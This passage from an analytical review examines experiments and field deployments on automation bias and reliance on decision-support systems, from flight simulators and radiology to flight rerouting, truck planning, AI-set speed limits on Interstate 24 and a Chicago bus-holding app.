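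Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation, because the fault was a plant valve that failed to close and the support system kept working. They also objected that the experiment measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. There were only eight crews in each condition, and the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis had lacked real operators in complex settings.

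The nuclear result is good evidence that professionals with a sound support system can handle trouble in the plant, much as a control room with an accurate twin might handle a crash better than one without. It does not show how a crew would perform if the system recommended the wrong procedure, which is the nuclear counterpart of a diversion past a school. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot deduce how people will perform in one from experiments on the other. If they are right, neither the students' error rates nor the nuclear crews' good results would transfer directly to planners.

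### Doctors with AI advice

Medical experiments are closer to a planner's situation in one respect, because the participants had often spent years learning to make the same judgement without help. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

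Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Both figures in each pair come from readers who saw a suggestion, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Unlike the life-support study, the experiment cannot show how many of the misrated images the same radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

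*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that readers also became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer. Cancers missed in this way are omission errors in the strict sense. The review includes a trial in which faulty advice from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, misled doctors even though they had trained in AI literacy. But Sánchez treats the evidence of harm as preliminary, because it comes from single studies or from designs that leave other explanations open.

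Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested advice that was a number instead of a category. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. In each round, the experts did half of the images under time pressure. The advice improved their estimates overall. The researchers counted automation bias only when an expert changed a correct initial answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, and found a rate of 7%.

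That looks small beside the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in the flight simulator, but the two figures may not be comparable. The students' 3.92 errors are only about 4% of all 100 events. If an aid is rarely wrong, errors will be a small share of all events even if people follow every piece of wrong advice. An agency that reports how rarely its planners approve a bad recommendation should therefore also report how many bad recommendations they received.

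With numerical advice, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards it. If I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight of advice is

(F − I) / (A − I)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. A pathologist who first estimates 30% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Time pressure increased the AI's influence and made the errors from automation bias larger, but it did not make automation bias more frequent.

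Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. Measuring how far people move towards advice would also suit planners, who often work with numbers such as queue lengths and delays. But the measure requires an initial estimate, and a planner who opens the twin's forecast first never makes one, so she cannot tell how much the forecast has influenced her judgement.

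More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as the very experienced radiologists did. But in a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experience might help people recognise a wrong answer on the screen more than it helps them notice a problem that never appears there. Years spent with reliable automation might also teach people to expect a warning whenever something is wrong. A senior planner could be the best person to judge a recommended route and still miss what the twin leaves out.

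### Officials and algorithm aversion

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no general automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision using a prediction and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Those who learned that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who learned that it came from a human expert.

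This contradicts the cockpit experiments less than it seems to, because Skitka's students had either an aid or no aid, whereas everyone in the Dutch experiments had advice. Someone who would approve a bad diversion whether it came from a digital twin or a consultant shows no automation bias by the Dutch comparison, but the diversion endangers the children on the school street either way. The Dutch result does rule out, at least for these decisions, the idea that people defer to a prediction simply because a computer made it.

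In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a social group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. If so, the finding may be specific to that moment, and officials elsewhere might behave differently.

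The idea extends to beliefs about streets, although the experiments did not test that. A planner who thinks nobody cycles on a certain road may accept a forecast that ignores cyclists, and open the cycling map only when she dislikes the twin's recommendation. She would then catch errors she was already inclined to suspect but miss those that match her own beliefs. Someone who looked only at how often she accepted the twin's recommendations would think she was using it critically.

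Other experiments found under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. One likely cause, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is that people expect automation to be perfect and so give each error too much weight. They describe a simulated warehouse task by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which the automation was right 75% of the time, whatever participants had been told to expect. Participants told to expect 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability. Those told to expect 90% judged it more accurately.

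Relying too little on advice can also lead to worse decisions, as in a randomised trial of doctors that Sánchez describes. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors could have done much better by following it more often. However, they had to decide what to ask the model rather than being shown a recommendation, so some of the lost benefit may reflect poor questions more than distrust.

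### What may separate the results

How much people rely on an aid seems to depend on whether they commit to an answer before they see its advice. In an experiment by Moes and colleagues (1999), students saw the aid's decision only after they had given their own, and 67% chose to ignore the aid. The pathologists had also made independent estimates, although two weeks earlier. In the flight simulator and the life-support plant, the aid's answer was available from the start. A planner who draws her own route before she opens the digital twin might therefore tend to rely on it too little, and one who starts from its recommendation might tend to rely on it too much. None of the experiments described here varied only the order, so this remains a plausible reading of several different studies.

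Two kinds of difficulty also matter. People tend to rely more on an aid when the task itself is hard, as Zhang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. They also check the aid's advice less when checking is hard, as in the life-support plant experiment. The effects of the diversion past the school are hard to forecast without a twin, but the route is easy to check on a map.

But people can follow wrong advice even when it is easy to check. In Skitka's experiment, the correct gauge was on the same screen as the wrong instruction, and students without the aid hardly ever misread it, though they were just as busy with the joystick as those with the aid. The result fits the attention theory, since having to keep a target centred gave students a reason to leave the gauges to the aid. It also fits a lack of motivation, because nothing serious happened if they pressed the wrong button.

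Researchers' decisions about whom to count can also change the result. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 36 students sorted shapes between an ellipse and a circle, with an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. Correct advice left their efficiency about the same as without an aid. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded four students who had been wrong on more than half of the difficult shapes when the better aid gave a wrong suggestion. They took such low scores as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task, but students who simply adopted the aid's answers would also score this low. The exclusion therefore removed the participants whose results most resembled those of a planner who approves whatever the digital twin recommends.

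### Rare errors without consequences

Each student in the flight simulator experienced 12 failures of the aid in little more than an hour of flying. A planner who receives 50 recommendations a year from a twin that is wrong 2% of the time would encounter one error a year. Researchers make errors more common in experiments because, at the planner's rate, they would have to follow 100 planners for a year to observe 100 responses to wrong advice.

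Frequent errors probably make people in experiments more careful than they would be in service. Students in the life-support plant who had seen one failure were much less likely to accept the next wrong diagnosis. Catching three bad instructions in half an hour gives a similar warning. A planner who meets her first serious error after four years of good diversions has had no such warning, so she might be more likely to accept it than the experiments suggest. However, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one no more often than students who had seen five, so the risk may not keep rising as the record of success gets longer.

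The lack of consequences has the opposite effect. The life-support students received €70 for completing the study, the flight students received course credit, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A planner has a professional reputation and knows that people will use the street she chooses. She might therefore check more carefully than a student, though this is less certain if the harm is slow to appear and nobody traces it back to her. Since researchers do not know how large either effect is, they cannot use a 43% error rate among students to predict the rate in a planning office.

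The timescales also differ. Participants with an aid in the first life-support experiment typically identified a fault in less than half a minute, while a planner may have several days and can ask a colleague. Manzey and colleagues also note that their laboratory study lasted only hours, whereas some effects develop over months or years in real work. Their students' ability to diagnose faults by hand did not decline, but the study was too short to be a good test of de-skilling.

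The participants' training had also told them which gauges were reliable and which readings identified each fault, so the experiments measured whether they would use evidence already pointed out to them. Planners whose digital twin leaves out schools have a harder task, because they must first think to ask about schools. The students' failures at the easier task give little reason to expect that planners would manage this one.

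## Experiments in which people chose routes and schedules with a recommending system

A recommended route is harder to check than a gauge reading, because several routes may be acceptable and people cannot compare the recommendation with an alternative they have not thought of. Researchers have studied this problem in tasks involving aircraft and delivery trucks, which are closer to a planner's work with a digital twin than the cockpit and life-support experiments are.

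### Rerouting flights around storms

*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) describes an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with 16 volunteers from its technical centre, none of whom had managed air traffic. In each of ten scenarios, a storm closed the planned route of five flights, and the participant had four minutes to choose a new route for each flight from the six still open. When the participant clicked on a route, its data appeared after three seconds, a delay meant to imitate a real tool's computing time. Transport planners do much the same when they simulate a closure in a digital twin.

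Participants tried to pick the route with the highest score. If W is the severity of the weather, A the number of aircraft in the participant's own airspace, B the number in the neighbouring airspace and D the delay in minutes, the score is

8.1 × (70 − W) + 14 × (20 − A) + 9 × (20 − B) + 7.4 × (20 − D)

A route with W = 12, A = 6, B = 6 and a delay of five minutes would score 903. Another route with worse weather (W = 22) but only three aircraft in the participant's airspace, and a saving of three minutes, would score 923. A participant who looked only at the weather would wrongly choose the first.

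In eight of the scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three for each flight and immediately displayed the data for those routes. When the tool was reliable, its single recommendation was the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. When it was unreliable, its single recommendation was the second best route for two flights and the third best for three, but never a dangerous one.

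Woroch and colleagues varied the workload with two side tasks: reporting crowded sectors and sorting messages. These required eight responses in the easier scenarios and 20, or one every 12 seconds, in the harder ones.

Scores were higher with reliable advice and lower under a heavy workload. Poor advice also did more harm under a heavy workload (p = 0.018, so chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than 2% of the time). It did little harm when participants had few side tasks, but led to the lowest scores in the experiment when they had many. Woroch and colleagues explain this by saying that participants with time to spare could test other routes, while busy ones had to take what the tool recommended. That is plausible, because testing the other five routes for all five flights would take 75 of the 240 seconds in waiting alone. But they don't report how many routes people tested,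 so the explanation is an inference from the scores.

The harm was also modest. In *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019), a follow-up with the same task, the possible scores for a scenario ranged from 2,895 to 4,425, and the actual scores ranged from 3,975 to 4,325. Even the lowest actual score was 71% of the way from the worst possible score to the best.

The original experiment compared better advice with worse. The paper reporting it analyses the scenarios without advice separately, and cites an experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues (2015) that compared advice with no advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft. In that experiment, people performed better even with the "unreliable" tool, which succeeded 80% of the time, than with no tool.

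In the follow-up, eight new participants learned the task from slides, without the interactive exercises used in 2017. Woroch and Zingale compared them with eight of the earlier participants. The link between workload and the harm from poor advice was not statistically significant this time (p = 0.069). A result so close to the threshold doesn't refute the earlier one, and the follow-up wasn't an independent test because half of its participants came from the earlier study.

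### Knowing when the tool is reliable

All the participants in the 2017 experiment knew that the tool's reliability would vary. Half also saw three extra slides and received a reference card explaining when the tool would be reliable. The tool used one of two algorithms, one that worked well for eastbound flights and one that worked well for westbound flights. A similar card for a digital twin might say that its forecasts are good on main roads with traffic counters and poor on side streets without them.

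The card included no percentages, because exact figures can mislead. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann in which some people agreed with an aid about as often as they had heard it was right. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time on a choice between two options, and someone accepts its advice 80% of the time without knowing when it is wrong. She will be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), whereas she would be right 80% of the time if she accepted every recommendation.

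The extra slides seem to have produced something like calibrated trust. On a ten-point scale, participants who had seen them rated the tool's performance at 7.19 when it was reliable and 4.03 when it was not. The other participants rated it at 5.46 and 4.75, and said they relied on it about equally in both cases. The two groups chose equally good routes under a light workload, but the group that had seen the slides did better under a heavy one.

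That advantage may be partly due to chance. In the follow-up, the new participants also did better under a heavy workload than the eight earlier ones, despite having received less interactive training. Judging by their ages, those eight were the 2017 group without the extra slides. If so, the same eight people did worse in both comparisons, and they may just have coped badly with pressure. Woroch and Zingale acknowledge that their new participants may have happened to be better at the task.

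Participants' descriptions of their own reliance were inconsistent. At the end of the 2017 experiment, they rated their likelihood of using a recommendation at 6.63 when busy and 4.75 when not. But when they rated how much they had relied on the tool immediately after each reroute, the averages were 5.16 under a heavy workload and 5.14 under a light one. Woroch and colleagues report the 0.02 difference as significant, so one of the averages may be a misprint. Planners who say they rely on a digital twin more when they are busy could also be describing how they expect to behave.

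### One recommendation or three

In the FAA experiment, participants chose better routes with one recommendation than with three when the tool was reliable. This is unsurprising, because accepting the single recommendation without thought gave them the best route for four flights out of five. With three, they had to work out which was best. An agency might hope to prompt that extra thinking by having its digital twin offer planners several options.

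Woroch and colleagues say that three recommendations led to better choices when the tool was unreliable, and they suggest offering several in that situation. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.264). The three options also never included the best route, so participants who compared only those three could not find it. A planner would be in a similar position if a digital twin that ignores pedestrians offered three diversions that all ran past schools.

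### Truck plans that people distrusted

Distrust may not protect people from a bad plan. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) asked 247 people recruited online to assign delivery trucks to regions in the way that would earn the most revenue. Long-haul trucks could cover up to three adjoining regions and short-haul trucks up to two. On each of four maps, a different simulated system proposed a plan that achieved between 40% and 100% of the best possible result. Participants had to check and correct each plan, using the revenue figures and with no time limit.

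Participants trusted the 40% system less than the perfect one, and they tended to rank the more accurate systems higher. Yet their final plans were significantly worse with the 80%, 60% and 40% systems than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that the cause was anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to its starting point even when a person has reason to doubt it.

Incomplete correction could produce the same pattern. Suppose a participant always closes half the gap between the proposed plan and the best one. She will turn a 40% plan into a 70% plan and an 80% plan into a 90% plan, however little she trusts either. Separating the two explanations would have required a group that planned from a blank map.

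The participants' average performance on the four maps ranged from 72.5% to 76.9%. If this is on the same scale as the systems' accuracy, and the four systems appeared equally often, accepting every plan unchanged would have given 70%. Checking the plans would then have raised performance by only a few percentage points.

The systems' accuracy explained only 3.4% of the variation in people's performance on the first map and 3.9% on the second, and had no significant effect on the third and fourth. People's trust in the systems also fell over time. But average performance did not change significantly from map to map, so people who had stopped following the systems were apparently no better at planning for themselves.

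Participants who said they were familiar with route planning tended to trust the systems more and perform worse (correlations of 0.23 and −0.23). Experienced radiologists and pathologists, by contrast, resisted wrong advice better than their junior colleagues. Online participants' self-reported expertise is a weak measure of actual expertise, so these correlations give little reason to worry about senior planners.

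### Pilots who drew a route and pilots who received one

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, four cases in which bad weather lay across a flight's route. Ten pilots had to draw a new route point by point, while the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and only they received a proposed route from the computer at the start of each case.

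In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. The computer's route passed close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots who could ask for a route chose it, as did nine of the ten who received one automatically. Only two of the ten who had to draw their own route chose it, and six of those ten stayed farther from the storm. Four of them also worked out detailed routes on both sides of it, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

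The pilots' comments as they worked suggest why. To draw the next leg, a pilot had to zoom in on a point where one path turned towards the storm and another stayed north. Pilots saw how close the first path came to the storm and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a finished route from the computer looked at it on the national map and decided that it seemed fine. Layton and colleagues consider the label "overreliance" too shallow because it leaves out how the design affected what the pilots looked at.

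Drawing a route had disadvantages too. In the second case, strong headwinds slowed the southern routes, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes still went south, and three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. All but one of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's suggestions went north.

In the third case, the computer recommended a bad route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed flying east, between two severe storms that could grow and merge. A western route was safer. The pilots had to supply knowledge about summer storms that the program lacked, much as a planner has to supply knowledge of the school in the tunnel example. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the eastern one, compared with three of those who could ask for a route and four of those who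 received one automatically.

Nine of the ten pilots who received the bad route automatically still worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew their own. But several of the nine rejected the western route only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then fell back on the eastern route without considering what would happen if its forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

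Each group had only ten pilots, so the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a 30% probability of a gap at least that large if the designs had no effect. The first case is much stronger evidence that a recommendation changes which route people choose, although the route in that case was reasonable.

Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, extended the comparison of the three designs to 27 airline dispatchers, who, like transport planners, plan from a desk. They concluded that a recommendation given early in a person's own thinking can affect how they assess the situation and evaluate alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

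### From monitoring to planning

*Automation and Complacency* (2018) is about monitoring, although its subtitle mentions "a Planning Task in the Transportation Domain". It tested 96 people on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simultaneous tasks based on flying. The automation was right 0%, 56.25%, 87.5% or 100% of the time, and an eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

*Automation Type and Reliability Impact on Visual Automation Monitoring and Human Performance* (Avril, Cegarra and colleagues, 2021) describes a 90-minute experiment with the same reliability levels. Participants looked less and less at automation that was always right, and more and more at automation that was always wrong. They also looked at the automation less when they trusted it more. This supports the attention theory of complacency, but the task did not involve comparing plans.

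Avril (2020) writes in the doctoral thesis *Automatisation de l'information et fiabilité* that there is practically no research on how unreliable information systems affect planners. The thesis adds a qualitative study of people's actual work in road-freight planning, but the study is not a controlled test of how they respond to wrong advice.

| Study | Participants | Task | Reliability of advice | Main result |
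|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | Reroute a flight around bad weather | Good or reasonable in three cases, poor in one | 18 of 20 pilots with computer suggestions took the proposed route in the first case, against 2 of 10 who drew their own |
| Smith and colleagues | 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots | Flight planning with three designs | Sometimes poor | An early recommendation affected how people assessed the situation and the alternatives |
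| Woroch and colleagues | 16 novices | Reroute five flights in four minutes | Usually the best route, or only second or third best | Poor advice did more harm under a heavy workload |
| Woroch and Zingale | 8 new novices and 8 from 2017 | Same | Same | The effect of workload on that harm was no longer significant |
| Frame and colleagues | 247 people online | Check and correct truck plans | 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best result | People trusted worse systems less but still made worse plans with them |
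| Avril and colleagues | People doing three tasks at once | Monitor automation for 90 minutes | Four levels, from always wrong to always right | People who trusted the automation more looked at it less |

### How a proposed plan affects the search

Together, the truck and flight experiments suggest that a proposed plan can narrow people's search for alternatives even when they don't trust it. No single experiment shows all of this, because Frame and colleagues measured trust but had no group that planned unaided, and Layton and colleagues, who had one, did not measure trust.

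When the case was easy and the proposal acceptable, the pilots hardly looked for alternatives. When the case was difficult and the proposal poor, most found an alternative, but some judged it more strictly than the proposal. An agency could address the lack of search by requiring planners to record one alternative to every recommendation. This would do little about the unequal standards, because a planner could draw a second diversion, reject it for one fault and approve the twin's.

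Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that pilots would have to compare them. The FAA tool instead recommended three routes with neighbouring scores. For a road closure, the equivalent of their suggestion would be one diversion on main roads and one on local streets, rather than three versions of the same shortcut. Layton and colleagues call the idea speculative and warn that people might fixate on the options shown and miss a better one.

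Anchoring on a good plan is useful. The computer's suggestion kept pilots away from the headwinds in the second case, and one pilot who drew his own route in the third case used 24% more fuel than necessary. Drawing a plan by hand helps most when the danger lies in a detail the system doesn't assess. A planner who draws a diversion street by street has to look at each street, which she could skip if she were approving a coloured line on a map of the whole city.

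### Small groups, short sessions and a single right answer

These planning experiments were small, except for the truck study, and most participants in the FAA and truck experiments were novices at the task. Woroch and colleagues expect experienced traffic managers to rely less on a tool when its recommendations conflict with solutions that have worked for them before. That could protect them from bad advice or make them reject good advice.

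Karp and Iannotta report that dispatchers in a trial at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from a system called Flyways over six months from mid-2020. The acceptance rate does not show whether their decisions were right. Flyways could suggest improvements while a dispatcher was already planning a route, so any anchoring might have favoured the dispatcher's own plan.

The FAA participants also learned from their mistakes faster than planners can, because after each scenario they saw the scores of all the routes, including those they had rejected. The FAA and pilot sessions lasted about three hours at most, too short to show whether people lose planning skill over weeks of relying on a system.

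The FAA and truck experiments each had one correct answer because the researchers had decided how to judge the options. Transport planners often have to argue about how to judge them, and residents, bus companies and drivers may each want something different.

In the last of the four flight-planning cases, the northern route around an isolated storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting toward it. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. The computer's suggestion had no clear influence, and Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to judge which pilots were right. Counting commission errors in such a case would require first deciding how much extra risk is acceptable to save three minutes.

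## Recommending systems at work in traffic, bus and rail control rooms

In an experiment, the researchers know which advice is wrong because they planned the errors. Nobody in a working control room has a list of the system's errors, so evaluators usually measure whether traffic improved and ask the staff what they think. Evaluations from Tennessee and Chicago report benefits for drivers and passengers, but contain much less about whether staff noticed when the system was wrong.

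### Who sets the speed limit on Interstate 24

Interstate 24 near Nashville carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day and has one of the highest crash rates in Tennessee. Since June 2023, 67 gantries along 17 miles have displayed variable speed limits, which drop in steps so that drivers slow down before they reach a queue. An AI system has calculated these limits since 8 March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* how their team at Vanderbilt University trained the system in a traffic simulator, where it learned from scores for safety and traffic flow.

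Every 30 seconds, the system reads traffic speeds and lane occupancy from roadside radar and chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each gantry. The traffic centre's software checks the limits against fixed rules and posts them. Operators do not approve the limits, and could not, because the system makes about 193,000 decisions a day across 67 gantries. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) lists posting speed limits among the system's "recommended actions", which could suggest that staff approve each one.

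People are more involved in the other measures. Technicians enter lane closures, which the system uses for the signs that show a red X over a closed lane. When a major crash sends traffic onto the parallel main road, the system recommends new signal timings there and emails the municipalities, which have to confirm them. These recommendations are the part of the system most like a digital twin's advice to a planner. But the main evaluation, the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), leaves them out because construction on the parallel road ran more than a year late.

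Automatic speed limits still depend on human judgement, but engineers exercise most of it in advance, when they set the rules. For example, they decided that the limit may fall by no more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next and must stay close to the actual speed of traffic. A poor rule affects every gantry until somebody notices, rather than the single incident that an operator's poor decision would affect.

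### What the 98% counts

Gigax, in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, credits the system with "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention". The figure is the share of the system's speed limits that reached the gantries without another piece of software changing them, though a reader could easily mistake it for how often operators agreed with the system.

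One rule changes the system's limits if they differ too much from actual traffic speeds, and another caps them at the legal maximum. A third prevents a single gantry from showing a higher limit than both its neighbours, as in the sequence 30, 60, 50. According to Zhang and colleagues, 98.4% of westbound limits and 97.6% of eastbound ones passed unchanged, excluding gantries where the legal maximum is below 70 mph. With those included, the shares fall to 81.3% and 87.4%, mainly because the system keeps choosing 70 mph there when traffic is light.

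Rush hour is a harder test, since choosing 70 mph for an empty road takes little skill. At peak times, 93.0% of westbound limits and 86.5% of eastbound limits passed unchanged, even when gantries with lower maximums are excluded.

A limit can also pass all the rules and be wrong, because the rules rely on the same radar as the system. If the radar misses a queue, the system could post 70 mph without breaking any rule.

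### How often the warnings were right

Zhang and colleagues measured how often drivers got a correct warning, using 276 cameras that track vehicles along about four miles of the road. They counted a 30 mph limit as a warning. When a vehicle slowed below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry had displayed a warning 88.6% of the time. 1.6% of warnings were false, meaning the vehicle stayed above 40 mph until the next gantry. The rule-based system that the AI replaced would have given correct warnings 74.4% of the time, with 1.7% false.

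The test covered the westbound morning peak on 15 weekdays in June 2024, so it doesn't show how well the system works at night or in winter.

Zhang and colleagues then scored the same system against its own radar data instead of the cameras. Correct warnings rose to 98.0%, so missed warnings appeared to fall from 11.4% to 2.0%, while false warnings appeared more common, at 8.0%. The radar readings are averages over 90 seconds and all lanes, which can hide a short, sharp slowdown. An agency that tests a digital twin only against the counters that feed it could be misled in the same way.

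### Fewer crashes, but how many fewer?

The Tennessee evaluation compares traffic before and after the gantries came into use in June 2023. The department did not want to deprive drivers of a possible safety benefit, so it never switched the system off for a comparison.

For the speed limits, the evaluators compared the year before with the year after. They counted crashes that happened when the nearest gantry showed a reduced limit. For the year before, they ran old radar data through the software to work out when it would have reduced the limit. These crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Crashes at other times rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month.

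Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month. That could still be a success, because traffic grew by 6.6% and crashes rose by about 19% and 9% on two nearby interstates. The 26% reduction reported in Zhang and colleagues' abstract appears to come from adding together a 14% fall and a 12% rise.

The AI also set the speed limits for only the last three and a half months of that year. A rule-based system set them before that, so the 14% is better evidence for variable speed limits than for AI.

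The evaluation reports that secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell by half. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a University of Tennessee study that the department also funded, found a fall of only 13.8%. It estimates a return of $1.13 for each dollar spent, compared with almost $5 in the department's evaluation. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how long the equipment will last and how to discount future benefits. But the estimates of annual savings from fewer crashes also differ, at $10.1 million and $29.8 million.

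Gu and Han also found that since the gantries came into use, peak congestion has started 20–30 minutes earlier and lasted 30–60 minutes longer, probably because of the system's cautious settings. They add that outside consultants and contractors hold much of the operational data, which makes impartial evaluation harder. The consultancy Stantec carried out the department's evaluation and also led the project's management.

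### What the technicians said

Some control room staff now use the speed limits as an informal alarm. When traffic slows unexpectedly, the AI reacts in less than a minute on average, while an incident typically enters the centre's records after more than nine minutes. These staff watch for reduced limits at unusual times or places, then look for the cause on a nearby camera. The camera provides an independent check because it does not depend on the radar. The centre logged a larger share of incidents than before, according to the department's evaluation.

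The same habit could lead to omission errors. One operator told the evaluators that she had set her screen to show only the gantries with reduced speed limits. This makes slowdowns easy to spot, but a car stopped on the shoulder at night may not slow traffic, in which case it would not appear on her screen.

Over about five months, the centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that the roadside cameras detected. That doesn't prove that staff relied too much on the speed limits, because there is no comparable figure from before the gantries were installed, and some of the crashes may have been minor. The department could start by checking whether most of the missed crashes had not triggered a lower limit.

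The evidence on how staff treat the AI's suggestions comes from interviews. The department invited five people and four responded, but only one, a morning-shift operator, answered the questions about suggestions. This operator rated the suggestions five out of five and said they were routinely what one would expect.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation concludes from this answer that staff modified or ignored a low percentage of suggestions, but it gives no count of either. One person's impression can't establish a percentage. A suggestion the operator expected also isn't necessarily correct, because after several months with the system an operator may have learned to expect whatever it usually recommends.

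The evaluation also treats less intervention by operators as an improvement, without checking whether the suggestions were right. It says the system must "get the operator to do it". By this standard, an operator who approved a dangerous diversion would count as a success. However, at least one operator, on the morning shift, still noticed a gap in the system and suggested that it should automatically close all lanes at the last exit before a full closure.

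### Bus drivers who kept to the timetable

In Chicago, many bus drivers did not follow instructions from a recommending system. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) describes a test of an app that showed supervisors when to hold a bus to keep buses arriving at even intervals. On busy routes, a late bus has more passengers to pick up and falls further behind, until the next bus catches up with it.

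A simple rule for holding a bus is

holding time = (gap to the bus behind − gap to the bus ahead) / 2

with no hold if the result is negative. Suppose a bus arrives four minutes after the one ahead, and the next is ten minutes behind. Holding it for three minutes makes both gaps seven minutes. The app's main recommendation came from an AI model that also considered the number of passengers, but supervisors could fall back on this simpler rule if the recommendation looked wrong.

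The first trial took place on route 81 over five days in October 2022, when staff absences were forcing the agency to cancel 15–25% of trips. Supervisors at one terminal told drivers when to leave. Drivers left within 45 seconds of the instructed time on only 28 of the 80 instructed departures (35%). In the second trial, on route 66 in November 2023, supervisors stood at stops along the route and asked drivers to wait. Drivers complied with 99 of 174 instructions (56.9%).

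The two rates are not directly comparable. On route 66, the researchers counted a driver as compliant if the bus stayed at the stop longer than 90% of buses without an instruction did. About one bus in ten would therefore pass this test even without an instruction. Drivers may also find it harder to leave while a supervisor is standing beside the bus.

Habit seems to explain much of the non-compliance. The further an instruction was from the timetable, the less likely drivers were to follow it. When supervisors told drivers to leave three to five minutes early, every driver who didn't comply left later than instructed, and so closer to the scheduled time. The agency had said it would not enforce punctuality during the trial, but drivers had worked under the old rule for years. Some also feared that a late departure would shorten their break.

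Drivers who did not comply with instructions tended to be more senior. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may be more confident in managing delays themselves. They also note that less experienced drivers may run into more delays and so receive more instructions, which could distort the comparison.

### Was it under-reliance?

Ignoring an instruction is under-reliance only if the instruction was right. Most of the Chicago instructions were probably right, since passengers waited less even though many drivers ignored them. On route 81, the average wait fell from 7.25 to 6.62 minutes in the morning peak and from 8.28 to 6.63 in the afternoon. On route 66, it fell from 5.13 to 4.83 minutes.

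These improvements may have other causes too. The researchers compared each trial with the two weeks before it, not with a similar route at the same time. Route 81 had an extra supervisor during the trial and about 6% more afternoon trips than before. Some drivers may also have had good reasons to leave, such as a waiting bus blocking traffic.

The effect of non-compliance depends on which drivers ignore instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2015 simulation by Phillips and colleagues in which holding buses achieved 88% of its maximum benefit even when each driver had a 50% chance of complying. The benefit fell substantially when the same drivers failed to comply every time. If senior drivers in Chicago consistently ignore instructions, the losses could be larger than one would expect from the overall compliance rate.

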